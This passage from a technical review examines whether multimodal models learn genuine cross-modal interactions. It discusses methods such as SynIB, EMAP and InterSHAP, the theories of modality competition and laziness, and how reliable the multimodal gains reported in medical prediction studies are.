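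The largest gains, 7.8 points on the missed items and 3.8 overall, both come from MUStARD. Each is an average over three runs, and on the missed items SynIB's score varied by 7.7 points and the competing method's by 10.

The items that the unimodal models miss are a questionable measure of interaction. On a yes-or-no task, random guessing would get 50% of them right, so a model can improve on this subset just by disagreeing with the unimodal models more often. SynIB's 52.9% on MUStARD is only 2.9 points above chance.

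The best rival's score on MUStARD, 45.1%, is even stranger, because this rival was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of unimodal models. If two models each assign more than half the probability to the wrong answer, so does their average. An ensemble of the models that defined the subset should therefore score zero, as it did on MOSI. The higher score on MUStARD implies that the ensemble's members differed from those models, perhaps because they came from other training runs. Which items count as "synergistic" would then depend partly on random variation between training runs.

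Kontras and colleagues also constructed an interaction from real recordings. They took clips of actors expressing six emotions, replaced the sound in some with a voice expressing a contradictory emotion, and labelled the results "ironic". Neither the face nor the voice alone identifies an ironic clip. When ironic clips were a tenth as common as an average emotion, SynIB scored 16.3 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed clips and false alarms. Ordinary fusion scored 6.4. When ironic clips were as common as an average emotion, ordinary fusion scored 39.7 and SynIB 35.3. When they were twice as common, the plain ensemble again scored highest, with 54.3.

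An ensemble can detect this kind of irony because the task does not require an interactive score. Suppose a model gives each emotion one point if the face shows it and one if the voice does, and always gives "ironic" one and a half. A happy face with a happy voice gives "happy" two points, so "happy" wins. A happy face with a sad voice gives "happy" and "sad" one point each, so "ironic" wins. Every class's score is a sum of one term per modality. An additive model can therefore detect the contradiction when there are seven possible answers, though it could not if the only answers were "ironic" and "not ironic".

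### Why a linear probe on separate representations fails

In *SynCo*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) studied networks that learn representations without labels. Their test, Trifeature, uses artificial images that each have one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. A fixed rule assigns each texture a partner colour. They trained the network on pairs of images in which the second image had the partner colour of the first image's texture, then tested whether its representation distinguished these pairs from others.

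To answer it, researchers freeze the network and train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Guessing gives 50%:

| Representation given to the probe | Accuracy on matching |
|---|---|
| The two images' separate representations, joined end to end | 50.00% |
| A linear prediction of the fused representation from the separate ones | 50.00% |
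| The fused representation | 77.58% |
| The fused representation minus that linear prediction | 87.24% |

The first result follows from algebra. The probe computes a weighted sum over two lists joined end to end, which is additive, so it has the same limitation as an additive model on the weather table. If stripes go with red and dots with blue, the scores of the two matching pairs add up to the same total as those of the two mismatched pairs, stripes with blue and dots with red. Any such probe must therefore misclassify at least one of the four pairs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. In practice the probe does no better than guessing. If mismatches are drawn evenly, every texture and every colour is equally common in matching and mismatched pairs, so the usual training loss is lowest when all pairs get the same score.

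The separate representations may therefore record texture and colour perfectly and lack only the comparison, despite the 50% result. Yarici and AlRegib found evidence for this in another experiment, where they replaced the linear prediction with nonlinear ones computed from the same separate representations. Probe accuracy on the prediction rose to 59.75% with a two-layer network and 71.47% with a four-layer transformer.

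SynCo subtracts the linear prediction from the fused representation and trains the remainder, which the prediction misses, to be similar for two altered copies of the same pair and different for different pairs. The remainder also contains information other than interactions, since a probe can still identify the shared shape from it with 81.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But SynCo improved on CoMM, the 2024 method it extends, which scored 71.6%. Two other recent methods, COrAL and InfMasking, scored 73.91% and 76.12%, and adding SynCo to InfMasking gave 77.89%. Standard training that only aligns the two images' representations stayed at 50%.

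These results confirm Liang and colleagues' conclusion on a much stricter test. They also show that the difficulty persists in 2026, since a reader who knew the rule and saw both images would score 100%.

### When joint training loses to separate models

Networks can also fail to use the separate evidence in each input. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in video clips. Accuracy was 72.6% with images alone, 71.4% with images and sound, and 70.0% with images, sound and optical flow (a map of movement between frames). The joint networks could have matched the image-only network by ignoring the added inputs, but training did not find that solution.

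Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting. The joint networks usually did better on training clips and worse on new ones, and the modalities overfitted at different speeds, so no single training schedule suited them all. They added a separate classifier for each modality alongside the joint one, then gave more weight to classifiers that improved on held-out clips and less to those that overfitted. On images and sound, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%.

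Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proposed a different mechanism and proved that it occurs in a simplified network. In their model, each modality usually identifies the correct class, but in a fraction μ of cases its signal is too weak. At the start of training, the random weights fit one modality's signal for a class slightly better than the other's. Learning speed grows with a power of the existing fit, so this small lead grows quickly. Once the leading modality fits the training data, little error remains to drive learning from the other, and the other's weights stay near their random starting values.

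The joint network's error on new cases is then approximately

p1μ1 + p2μ2

where p1 and p2 are the chances that each modality wins. If the signals are too weak in 5% and 10% of cases and each modality wins half the time, the joint network errs in 7.5% of cases, more than the better modality alone. *Modality competition* has become a standard explanation, and *MILES* (2025), a method for adjusting each modality's learning rate, still starts from it. But the network in the proof adds one term per modality, so it could not represent an interaction however well it trained. The theorem concerns the loss of separate evidence only.

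Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, call the same symptom "modality laziness". They assume that networks learn the most predictive features first and stop when the training error reaches zero. A jointly trained network can reach zero with a few easy features from each modality, while a network trained on one modality has to learn more of that modality's features. They also define "paired features", whose product across the two modalities predicts the answer, as in the weather example. They prove that an ensemble of separately trained networks is likely to outperform a joint network when the paired features that joint training learns contribute less to prediction than the single-modality features it misses.

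Comparisons by Du and colleagues and by Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, show that the winner depends on the task:

| Dataset | Task | Average of separate models | Ordinary joint training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | actions | 86.8% | 82.3% | Du and colleagues |
| ModelNet40 | 3D objects | 91.9% | 90.1% | Du and colleagues |
| VGG-Sound | sounds | 46.1% | 49.5% | Du and colleagues |
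| CREMA-D | emotions | 71.7% | 62.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| AVE | events | 70.5% | 66.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| MOSI | sentiment | 70.5% | 73.0% | Chen and colleagues |

On four of these six tasks, the more accurate model is also the one whose output divides exactly into a contribution from each source.

Better results from joint training don't prove interaction either. On VGG-Sound, Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoders of the separate models and reached 51.0%, against 46.1% for averaging. A linear classifier on joined features is additive, like the linear probe on Trifeature, so the extra five points must come from weighing the separate evidence better, although Du and colleagues took them as a sign that the task benefits from cross-modal interaction.

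### Where the explanations conflict

Kontras and colleagues' diagnosis seems to contradict the accounts based on competition and laziness, in which the network neglects some features because easier ones have already removed the error that would have driven learning. In the XOR mixture, the neglected examples produced the strongest training signal, yet the network still failed to learn the rule.

Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the tasks. In the mixture, each example's answer lies in only one place, so no easy feature can reduce the error on an XOR example, and the network has to learn the rule or memorise the example. In the shortcut task, every example has an easy feature, as the theories of competition and laziness assume, and ordinary training failed as the shortcut grew stronger. *SynIB* gives both explanations for the failure. It states in its introduction that the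 network learns interactions but quickly overfits them, and in its conclusion that the network fits single-modality signals first and never learns the interaction.

If memorisation is the problem, more varied examples of the interaction should help even when easy cues remain, whereas if competition is the problem, weakening those cues should help even with the same number of examples. Balancing the modalities addresses competition, but a network can rely equally on two sources and still only add up their separate contributions, without learning the interaction. On the items that all unimodal models missed, one balancing method raised accuracy from 33.8% to 45.9% for hateful memes but lowered it from 19.2% to 11.0% for humour.

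Chen and colleagues' method, MSCR, adds two terms to that balancing method. One penalises the fused prediction for changing a lot when a modality is swapped with another example's. The other requires the fused prediction to have a lower loss than the average of the unimodal predictions by a fixed margin. A gate applies both terms mainly to examples where even the best unimodal predictor gives the correct answer a low probability. MSCR was more accurate than the balancing method on all five datasets they tested. On the CREMA-D items that both unimodal predictors missed, it raised accuracy from 10.1% to 18.4%.

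An additive model can also beat the average, so the margin does not require an interaction. When the two sensors in the earlier medical example agree, averaging their probabilities leaves the doctor 90% certain, while adding their log-odds gives nearly 99%.

MSCR's penalty on change also conflicts with SynIB, which trains the model to become less certain when a modality loses its information. Chen and colleagues concede that swapping a modality can disrupt useful interactions, so making the model less sensitive to swaps doesn't guarantee synergy. Yet both methods have reported gains on the items that unimodal models miss, which is a further reason to doubt that accuracy on those items measures interaction.

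## Medical studies that compare multimodal and single-source models

On constructed tasks and video benchmarks, joint training sometimes does better than training on a single source and sometimes does worse. In medicine, however, hundreds of research teams have published comparisons between single-source models and models that combine scans, slides, blood tests or notes, and nearly all report a gain from combining sources.

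### How large the reported gain is

*Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 432 deep-learning papers from 2018 to 2024. The review counted data as multimodal only if it came from different medical specialties, so a CT scan with a biopsy slide qualified but two kinds of MRI scan did not. In 72% of the papers, the multimodal model did better than a single-source one, while 5% found no notable improvement and 22% made no comparison.

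The review's abstract gives an average improvement of 6.2 percentage points in AUC, based on 48 of its 432 papers. Schouten and colleagues picked three or four papers per organ system from those that clearly described a single-source baseline, then averaged the differences in AUC between the multimodal and single-source models. The skin, with 24 papers in the review, therefore counts about as much as the nervous system, with 122.

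Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, defined the gain more exactly. They took each study's best single-source model as the baseline and computed

relative gain = 100 × (multimodal AUC − unimodal AUC) / unimodal AUC

The mean gain over 61 studies was 4.4% of the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 5.7, so it isn't directly comparable with 6.2 points. A 4.4% gain raises a baseline of 0.80 to 0.835, which means that the model ranks three or four more pairs of patients correctly in every hundred. Of the 73 studies that compared the two kinds of model, 69 favoured the multimodal one, one favoured the single-source one and three had mixed results. Papers report the units of these gains inconsistently. An earlier review by Kline and colleagues found an average gain of 6.4, which Schouten and colleagues cite as percentage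 points and Yang and colleagues as a percentage.

A narrower review covers models that predict cancer survival from tissue slides and molecular data such as gene activity. Jennings, Broad and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, found 48 such studies. The multimodal model did better in 33 of the 34 studies that made a comparison with a single source. The gain varied a lot and was often modest. Jennings and colleagues suggest that the sources overlap, since some mutations change how a tumour looks under the microscope. In PID terms, much of the information would then be redundant.

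The exception is MultiSurv, a model for 33 kinds of cancer. Its C-index, the equivalent of AUC for survival times, was 0.787 with several sources combined but 0.809 with clinical data alone. Gene activity alone gave 0.758 and slides alone 0.569. It is unclear whether the combined model received the clinical data. Jennings and colleagues write that it used slides and molecular data, but their tables list six sources, including clinical data. If it had the clinical data, the extra sources made it worse, although it could have ignored them. If it didn't, the result shows only that facts such as age, tumour stage and type of cancer predict survival better than expensive measurements do. That wouldn't be surprising across 33 cancers, because some are far deadlier than others.

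Adding a third data source can also fail to improve predictions, even when adding a second did. *HGASurv* (2026) compares 19 existing methods on brain, bladder and endometrial cancers. The best multimodal result beat the best single-source result in all three cancers. But the existing methods that added clinical data to slides and genes beat the strongest slide-and-gene method only in endometrial cancer.

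### Comparisons within one study and between studies

A meta-analysis found no clear gain from multimodal models in triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form that doesn't respond to hormonal or HER2-targeted drugs. Carlini, Foca and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting pathological complete response to neoadjuvant therapy*, pooled results from models that predict whether treatment before surgery will eliminate all invasive cancer. The pooled AUC was 0.80 for nine multimodal cohorts and 0.77 for eleven unimodal ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.337).

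The studies behind the other reviews mostly compare two models on the same patients, whereas Carlini and colleagues compare results from different studies, with different patients on each side. If response is unusually easy to predict at one hospital, two models tested on the same patients there will both score higher and the difference between them will change little, but a comparison between studies will have higher scores on only one side.

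Suppose adding a second source raises AUC by exactly 0.03 at every hospital, but single-source AUCs range from 0.65 to 0.90 across hospitals. Every large within-study comparison would find a gain of about 0.03. A comparison of nine hospitals that used two sources with eleven others that used one could easily find no gain, or a gain of 0.06.

The p-value is therefore weak evidence against a gain. By a rough calculation from the two published confidence intervals (0.75 to 0.85 and 0.70 to 0.82), the true difference could be anything from a five-point advantage for unimodal models to an eleven-point advantage for multimodal ones. That range includes Schouten and colleagues' figure of 6.2 points. In one study that Carlini and colleagues reviewed, adding a slide-based score to a clinical model raised its AUC from 0.839 to 0.890 within a single dataset.

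One advantage of comparing models across studies is that a team whose paper is about a single-source model has a strong incentive to make that model good. A team presenting a multimodal model has less incentive to improve the single-source version it hopes to beat. However, patients may differ systematically between studies. Carlini and colleagues point out that people with complete imaging, slides and molecular tests may not be typical of everyone with the disease.

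The same caution applies to rectal cancer. *Prediction Models for Pathological Response to Neoadjuvant Chemoradiotherapy* gives pooled AUCs of 0.875 for six multimodal models, 0.885 for thirteen models that used MRI features, and 0.820 for eight that used clinical factors. The meta-analysis didn't test these differences formally.

### Weak baselines and larger models

How much a second source adds depends heavily on how good the first model was. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compares two ways of training models on health records and chest X-rays:

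| Training framework | Records only (AUC) | Records and X-rays (AUC) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFuse | 0.760 | 0.819 | 5.9 points |
| MedCertAIn | 0.825 | 0.835 | 1.0 point |

A team that tested only MedFuse would have reported a gain close to the average in Schouten and colleagues' review. But MedCertAIn's records-only model outperforms MedFuse's multimodal one, so better training improved prediction slightly more than adding X-rays did. Even MedCertAIn's one-point gain from combining sources may be an overestimate, because its single-source versions lacked one part of its training method.

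X-rays helped more when the model could leave uncertain cases unclassified, raising the AUC on that version of the task from 0.807 to 0.857. Like the second sensor in the earlier example, they helped by showing which cases were uncertain.

Unequal tuning can also weaken a baseline. In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested many models on the same intensive-care patients with the same basic training settings. They then ran an automated search over the settings specific to each method. Eight multimodal methods had such settings and got up to 20 attempts each, while the single-source models got none. They found that multimodal models did better when every patient had both records and an X-ray, with the gains concentrated in certain diseases. When X-rays were missing, the advantage shrank quickly unless the model was designed to handle missing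 data. This matters because only 7,149 of the 26,947 stays in their data had a suitable X-ray.

Some studies compare a multimodal model with a single-source model that isn't the best one available. In *Artificial intelligence-based tongue image analysis for non-invasive screening of gastric cancer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) review models that screen for stomach disease from photographs of the tongue. They cite a gain from 0.68 with clinical risk factors to 0.75 with photographs added, in 1,995 patients from outside the development group. But elsewhere the review seems to give 0.75 for the photographs alone. If so, the combination did no better than the photographs. Yang and colleagues' rule of comparing against the best single-source model avoids this problem.

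A multimodal model usually has more parameters as well as more data, and none of these averages adjusts for the extra parameters. One control would be to train the same network with the second source shuffled among patients, which keeps the network's size but removes the source's information about each patient. If the shuffled version predicted as well as the real one, that information would not explain any improvement over the single-source model. Extra parameters also make overfitting more likely in a small cohort, so an unadjusted comparison can hide a real benefit from the second source.

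### Small cohorts, missing results and shared datasets

In the breast-cancer literature, the median internal validation group had 48 patients. If 20 of them respond to treatment, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.93. A multimodal model and a single-source model tested on the same patients will have correlated chance errors. If that correlation is 0.7 and the multimodal model's true AUC is 0.03 higher, it would still score lower in more than a quarter of such comparisons.

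Chance alone should make multimodal models lose in some small studies, so a collection of such studies in which they almost never lose is suspicious. Some teams may not publish unfavorable results, and others may keep adjusting the multimodal model until it performs better. Carlini and colleagues tested for unpublished results and found that those of small studies were lopsided (p = 0.029), which could mean that disappointing ones were missing. They advise caution because the test covered only 20 very different cohorts. The test also concerned the AUCs of all models rather than the multimodal gain. In intensive care, a record of 69 wins out of 73 is more believable because the median study had 11,425 patients, and chance would produce far fewer losses in studies of that size.

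Picking the best of several models adds to the bias. Both Yang and colleagues and Jennings and colleagues recorded each study's best-performing multimodal model. If a team tests five equally good designs whose errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. The single-source baseline's score is inflated less if the team tried fewer versions of it.

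Few studies report enough to judge how much of a gain is due to chance. Schouten and colleagues note that papers rarely test their improvements for statistical significance. *A systematic review of multimodal machine learning models for heart failure classification* found that only two-thirds of the 12 studies reporting an AUC gave a confidence interval. Reported intervals can be very wide. In *Multiphasic CT-based multimodal deep learning model for predicting early hepatocellular carcinoma recurrence*, a comparison model for liver cancer scored 0.696 on validation patients, with an interval from 0.400 (worse than guessing) to 0.942.

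Prospective tests, in which researchers collect data from new patients after building the model, are rare. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) reports one from two intensive-care units in a single health system, where models predicted who would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The model that used both chest X-rays and patient records had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.752 for a records-only model. But only 14 of the 247 cases needed a ventilator, and the records-only model was an earlier system. A larger internal test set was used to compare the multimodal model with a records-only model trained on the same patients, and there the gain in AUC was 0.076 instead of 0.108.

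The model with X-rays had a higher AUC, but it missed more of the patients who needed a ventilator. At the alarm threshold that Lu and Nemati had fixed in advance, it caught only 39% of them, compared with 74% for the model that used records alone, though it also raised far fewer false alarms. These percentages correspond to 9 and 17 out of 23 cases, and neither is possible with the 14 cases the paper describes. The models' scores may therefore come from a different set of cases.

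Most models have not been tested on patients from another hospital. Schouten and colleagues found that 82% of studies used only internal validation. In intensive care, 8 of 86 studies used external data, and in Jennings and colleagues' review, 5 of 48 tested the multimodal model on external data. A lower score at another hospital wouldn't by itself undermine the multimodal model's advantage, since the single-source model would probably do worse there too. The advantage shrinks only if the multimodal model's score drops more, which might happen because each added source varies with local practices, such as how a laboratory stains slides or sequences genes.

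All 48 cancer studies also used the same public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas. The 33 results that favored multimodal models are therefore not independent confirmations, and some may depend on quirks of that collection. Jennings and colleagues rated all 48 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

The evidence that combining sources improves prediction is still fairly convincing, at least for intensive care, where the cohorts are large and Yang and colleagues used the strongest single source as the baseline. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and most of these faults would exaggerate it.

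### Separate evidence or interaction

Even a reliable gain doesn't show how the model used the second source. *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (2025) combines its sources in an additive final step, so how the model used them is known. The researchers trained separate models on gene activity, slides and written pathology reports, each producing one risk score per patient. They then fed the scores into a Cox model, a standard survival model in which the logarithm of the risk is a weighted sum of the inputs. The best single source had a C-index of about 0.75, pairs reached 0.774 to 0.780, and all three together reached 0.788.

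That is a gain of about four points with no cross-modal interaction in the score. The fusion step adds only one weight per source, so the gain can't come from a large fusion network either. The model's log-risk for each patient is exactly the sum of a part from the genes, a part from the slides and a part from the report. A model with interactions might have done better still.

The design of most medical models doesn't determine whether the sources interact. Schouten and colleagues found that 79% use intermediate fusion, usually by joining the learned representations end to end. The score is additive if a single linear layer follows, but it need not be if several layers do. Lu and Nemati's model uses a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the X-ray relative to the records. Since the gate depends on both sources, the same X-ray can count for more in one patient than in another.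 On the internal test set, this model reached an AUC of 0.833. An attention-based fusion network also allowed interaction but reached only 0.776, barely above the 0.757 for records alone.

The gate may have captured a real interaction or simply made the separate evidence in each source easier to learn. Yin and colleagues conclude from similar results that cross-modal mechanisms capture clinically meaningful dependencies that simple joining misses. But a better fusion method can also extract more of the separate evidence, as the additive classifier on VGG-Sound did. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare the fusion network with the best additive model of the same inputs, tuned just as carefully and tested on the same patients.

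## Measuring how much trained models rely on interactions

Comparing a fusion network with a separate, badly tuned additive model makes interactions look important when they aren't. Hessel and Lee avoid this problem by removing the interactions from the trained network's own scores and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

### Removing interactions from a model's scores

Hessel and Lee call the method EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive function projection. It replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that an additive model could give. For a test set of N posts, it has four steps:

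1. Score every text with every photograph. This makes N² pairs, most of which nobody ever posted.
2. Average each text's scores over all the photographs.
3. Average each photograph's scores over all the texts.
4. For each real post, add its text's average to its photograph's average, then subtract the average of all N² scores.

The subtraction is necessary because both averages include the model's overall tendency to give high or low scores, which would otherwise count twice.

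Suppose a test set contains only the picnic post and the Liverpool post, and a model calls a post sarcastic if its score is above zero:

| | Flooded field | Beautiful weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect day for a picnic!" | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Complaint about "rubbish weather" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The real posts are at the top left and bottom right, and the model correctly classifies both as sarcastic. EMAP gives the picnic post 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the Liverpool post 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Without interactions, the model misclassifies the Liverpool post, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

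Hessel and Lee's algorithm and worked example both subtract the overall average, but one of their equations has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. Anyone who used that equation here would get 5 and 1 and conclude that the model had lost nothing.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come closer to the original table in total squared error. The main computational burden is the number of pairs, since a test set of 1,000 posts requires a million scores. For large datasets, they run EMAP repeatedly on random samples of 500.

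EMAP detects only the interactions that affect performance. Suppose a sarcasm model gives a score of 4 to cheerful text over a grim photograph and −4 to the other three combinations. EMAP changes these scores to 2, −2, −2 and −6. Every score moves by two points, which shows that the model contains an interaction, but no score changes sign, so the classifications stay the same. If accuracy stays the same after EMAP, additive scores would have been enough for those decisions, even if the model is not additive.

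### EMAP on balanced and natural tasks

Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on an artificial task that requires an interaction. Each example contains two hidden lists of 100 numbers, one per modality, and the answer is whether their dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) is positive. A neural network reached 99.0% accuracy, which EMAP reduced to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An additive linear model scored 52.8% with and without EMAP.

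In VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, each question is paired with two images that have different answers. LXMERT, a transformer trained on images and text, answered 70.3% correctly, and 40.5% after EMAP removed the interactions between image and question from its predictions. On GQA, another balanced set of questions, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% on VQA 2.0 and 18.1% on GQA, so LXMERT was also using separate evidence from each source.

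The main experiment used seven tasks built from social-media posts that nobody had balanced in this way. For each task, Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to the best of several models that could represent interactions:

| Task | Measure | Linear additive model | Best interactive model | Same model after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: author's intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and text | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
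| Instagram: contextual relation of image and text | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: what the image adds to the text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, smaller set | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, larger set | accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions barely reduced performance. The larger sentiment set shows why comparing two models can mislead. The interactive model beat the linear one by nearly five points, but it kept almost all of that lead after EMAP removed its interactions. The gain must therefore have come from better use of the text and the image separately, though many researchers would have taken it as evidence of interaction.

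Hessel and Lee found that predictions before and after EMAP agreed in more than 95% of cases on those six tasks, so the similar performance was not the result of many new errors and new successes cancelling out.

The exception was the Twitter task about what an image adds, where EMAP lowered performance by 2.4 F1 points. Even there, the interaction was weak. EMAP left 85.5% of the predictions unchanged, whereas retraining the same model from a different random start left only 75.5% unchanged. When EMAP changed a prediction and either the original or the new one was right, the original was right 55% of the time.

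### Why the natural tasks showed so little interaction

Hessel and Lee offer three hypotheses. The tasks may not require complex reasoning across modalities. Interactions may take more data to learn than these datasets provide. Or the models may process each modality too poorly to learn interactions between them, in which case better text and image models would help.

Useful functions may not be mostly additive. With one yes-or-no feature per modality, an additive model can fit 14 of the 16 possible logical functions, all except XOR and its opposite. But a random sample of more than five million logical circuits with three features per modality contained none that an additive model could fit perfectly.

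The first hypothesis is hard to believe for the three tasks that ask how an image relates to its text. Part of the Twitter task is to decide whether the picture shows what the words describe, and adding a score for the words to a score for the picture is unlikely to work well for that. The best model reached an F1 of only 53.4, so it probably relied on typical features of each modality and missed much of the relation between them.

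The second hypothesis fits the XOR experiments, in which a network memorised about 180 examples without learning the rule. The Instagram tasks had only 1,300 posts and the smaller sentiment set about 600. But the Reddit task had 87,000, and performance on it also barely dropped, so if it contains useful interactions, a larger dataset was not enough to reveal them.

The third hypothesis is a reason not to apply these results to current models. LXMERT and the networks that supplied the other models' text and image features (RoBERTa and EfficientNet) all date from 2019. Today's vision-language models are far better at reading text and recognising objects, and published EMAP results for them are hard to find. The test takes a lot of computation, since 500 questions require 250,000 model runs.

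In the closest recent work, *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) used a test that takes less computation. They ran models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters on 23 visual question-answering benchmarks, replaced either the image or the question with one from another example, and measured how far accuracy fell. The models depended on having both on only four benchmarks, where they had little success with either alone.

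This test doesn't distinguish interaction between sources from evidence that each source provides on its own, because it never adds the two contributions back together as EMAP does. Shuffling the readings from one of the two noisy sensors in the earlier medical example would cut accuracy from 90% to 70%, even though the best score in that example is a plain sum, with no interaction. *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026), a study of models that combine images with tables of data, has the same problem. It keeps one modality fixed, draws the other at random 256 times, and treats any advantage of the full model over the resulting estimate as genuine interaction. An additive model would also have that advantage if both sources contained useful evidence.

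### From Shapley values to an interaction score

EMAP requires correct answers to measure a loss of accuracy, and it can miss interactions that don't change accuracy. Another family of methods measures how much of the model's output comes from interactions, whether or not those interactions improve accuracy. These methods are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

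The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a team's total gain among its members that meets four conditions, which *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) lists. The shares must add up to the total gain. Members who contribute equally to every possible team must get equal shares. A member who always adds exactly what they would earn alone must get that amount. If two games are combined, each member's share must be the sum of their shares in the two.

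For a multimodal model, the members are the modalities and the earnings are the score. The calculation requires a score for each possible team, including the empty one, so researchers mask the missing modalities. If masking means averaging over the alternatives, the earlier table gives these scores for the picnic post:

- neither modality: 1
- text only: 2
- photograph only: 2
- both: 6

Adding the text first raises the score from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. Adding it after the photograph raises the score from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. The text's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 2.5. The photograph's is also 2.5, and the two values add up to the full rise from 1 to 6.

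The two numbers conceal the interaction. An additive model in which text and photograph each contributed 2.5 points would have the same Shapley values. The Shapley interaction index recovers the difference:

score with both − score with text − score with photograph + score with neither

For the picnic post, the index is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. EMAP lowered the post's score by the same amount, from 6 to 3. With this kind of masking, the index for two modalities always equals the model's score minus its EMAP score.

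*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) turns the index into a percentage called InterSHAP. It subtracts each modality's half of the interaction from that modality's Shapley value and calls the remainder the main effect. For the picnic post, each main effect is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. InterSHAP is the interaction's share of the total, ignoring signs, which here is 3 / (1 + 1 + 3) = 60%.

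To score a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each main effect and each interaction over all examples, drop the signs, and then compute the interaction's share of the total. In the Liverpool post, both main effects are −1 and the interaction is again 3, so this post also scores 60%. But the main effects average to zero over the two posts, so the dataset's InterSHAP is 100%. Averaging first inflates the score here because the main effects cancel and the interactions don't. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order so that opposing effects would cancel, which they say prevents inflated scores. They also define a local version, which computes the share for each example before averaging and would give 60%.

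### What InterSHAP detects

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data for which they knew the rule. It gave 99.7% for an exact XOR function used in place of a trained model, and 0% for a function that needed only one modality. It gave 98.0% and 0.2% for a small neural network trained on the same two tasks.

Two other results show that a network's InterSHAP score is a poor guide to whether the task requires interactions. When both modalities contained the same information, so that either was enough, the InterSHAP score was 38.6%. When the data contained no information about the answer, it was 57.8%, because the network had learned interactions in noise. InterSHAP counted these interactions but EMAP did not, since removing them barely changed the network's performance.

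Hu and colleagues' *SHAPE* score applies the same four-term formula to accuracy instead of the model's output. On the data with duplicated information, it gave −47.1. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to the masking, but applying the formula to accuracy would by itself produce a similar number. If either modality alone is enough for 100% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, the result is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50.

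InterSHAP has a related weakness, because Wenderoth and colleagues compute it from probabilities, and a model that is additive in log-odds can appear to have interactions on that scale. If both noisy sensors are positive, the probability of disease is 0.99, compared with 0.90 for one sensor and 0.50 for none. The main effects are then 0.40 each and the interaction is −0.31, or 28% of the total in absolute terms. On the log-odds scale, the interaction is zero. Some of the interaction InterSHAP measures may therefore come only from the conversion to probabilities.

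Interactions are even harder to measure with more than two modalities. On versions of the XOR task, the network's score fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest that these versions contain less synergy and that the network learned them less well, but they can't rule out a fault in the score. The index measures interactions between pairs of modalities, so it may miss one that requires three at once. The number of combinations to test also doubles with each added modality.

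On medical data the scores were mostly low. Networks that identified blood-cell types from gene activity and proteins scored between 0.4% and 1.9%, and interactions had no effect on performance as measured by EMAP. The rarest type, with 97 of the 7,132 cells, was an exception. Its predicted probability rose from 0.007 to 0.529 when the network had both sources, and interactions accounted for about 0.45 of that rise. Wenderoth and colleagues conclude that the smaller classes depend largely on interactions. But in their chart for the second-rarest type, most of the rise comes from gene activity.

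### Four ways to combine slides and genes in brain cancer

In medicine, the most direct test of whether multimodal models rely on interactions comes from Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*. Gliomas are the most common malignant tumours that start in the brain. The study used tissue slides and gene activity from 575 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, 195 of whom had died. Separate encoders turned each source into a list of 2,048 numbers, and four fusion networks used these lists to predict risk:

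| Fusion design | Parameters | C-index | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists joined end to end, then several layers | 8.8 million | 0.636 | 4.82% |
| Cross-attention | 1.8 million | 0.814 | 3.03% |
| Bilinear (multiplies the two sources) | 0.54 million | 0.819 | 3.72% |
| Gated (weights depend on both sources) | 3.2 million | 0.807 | 4.45% |

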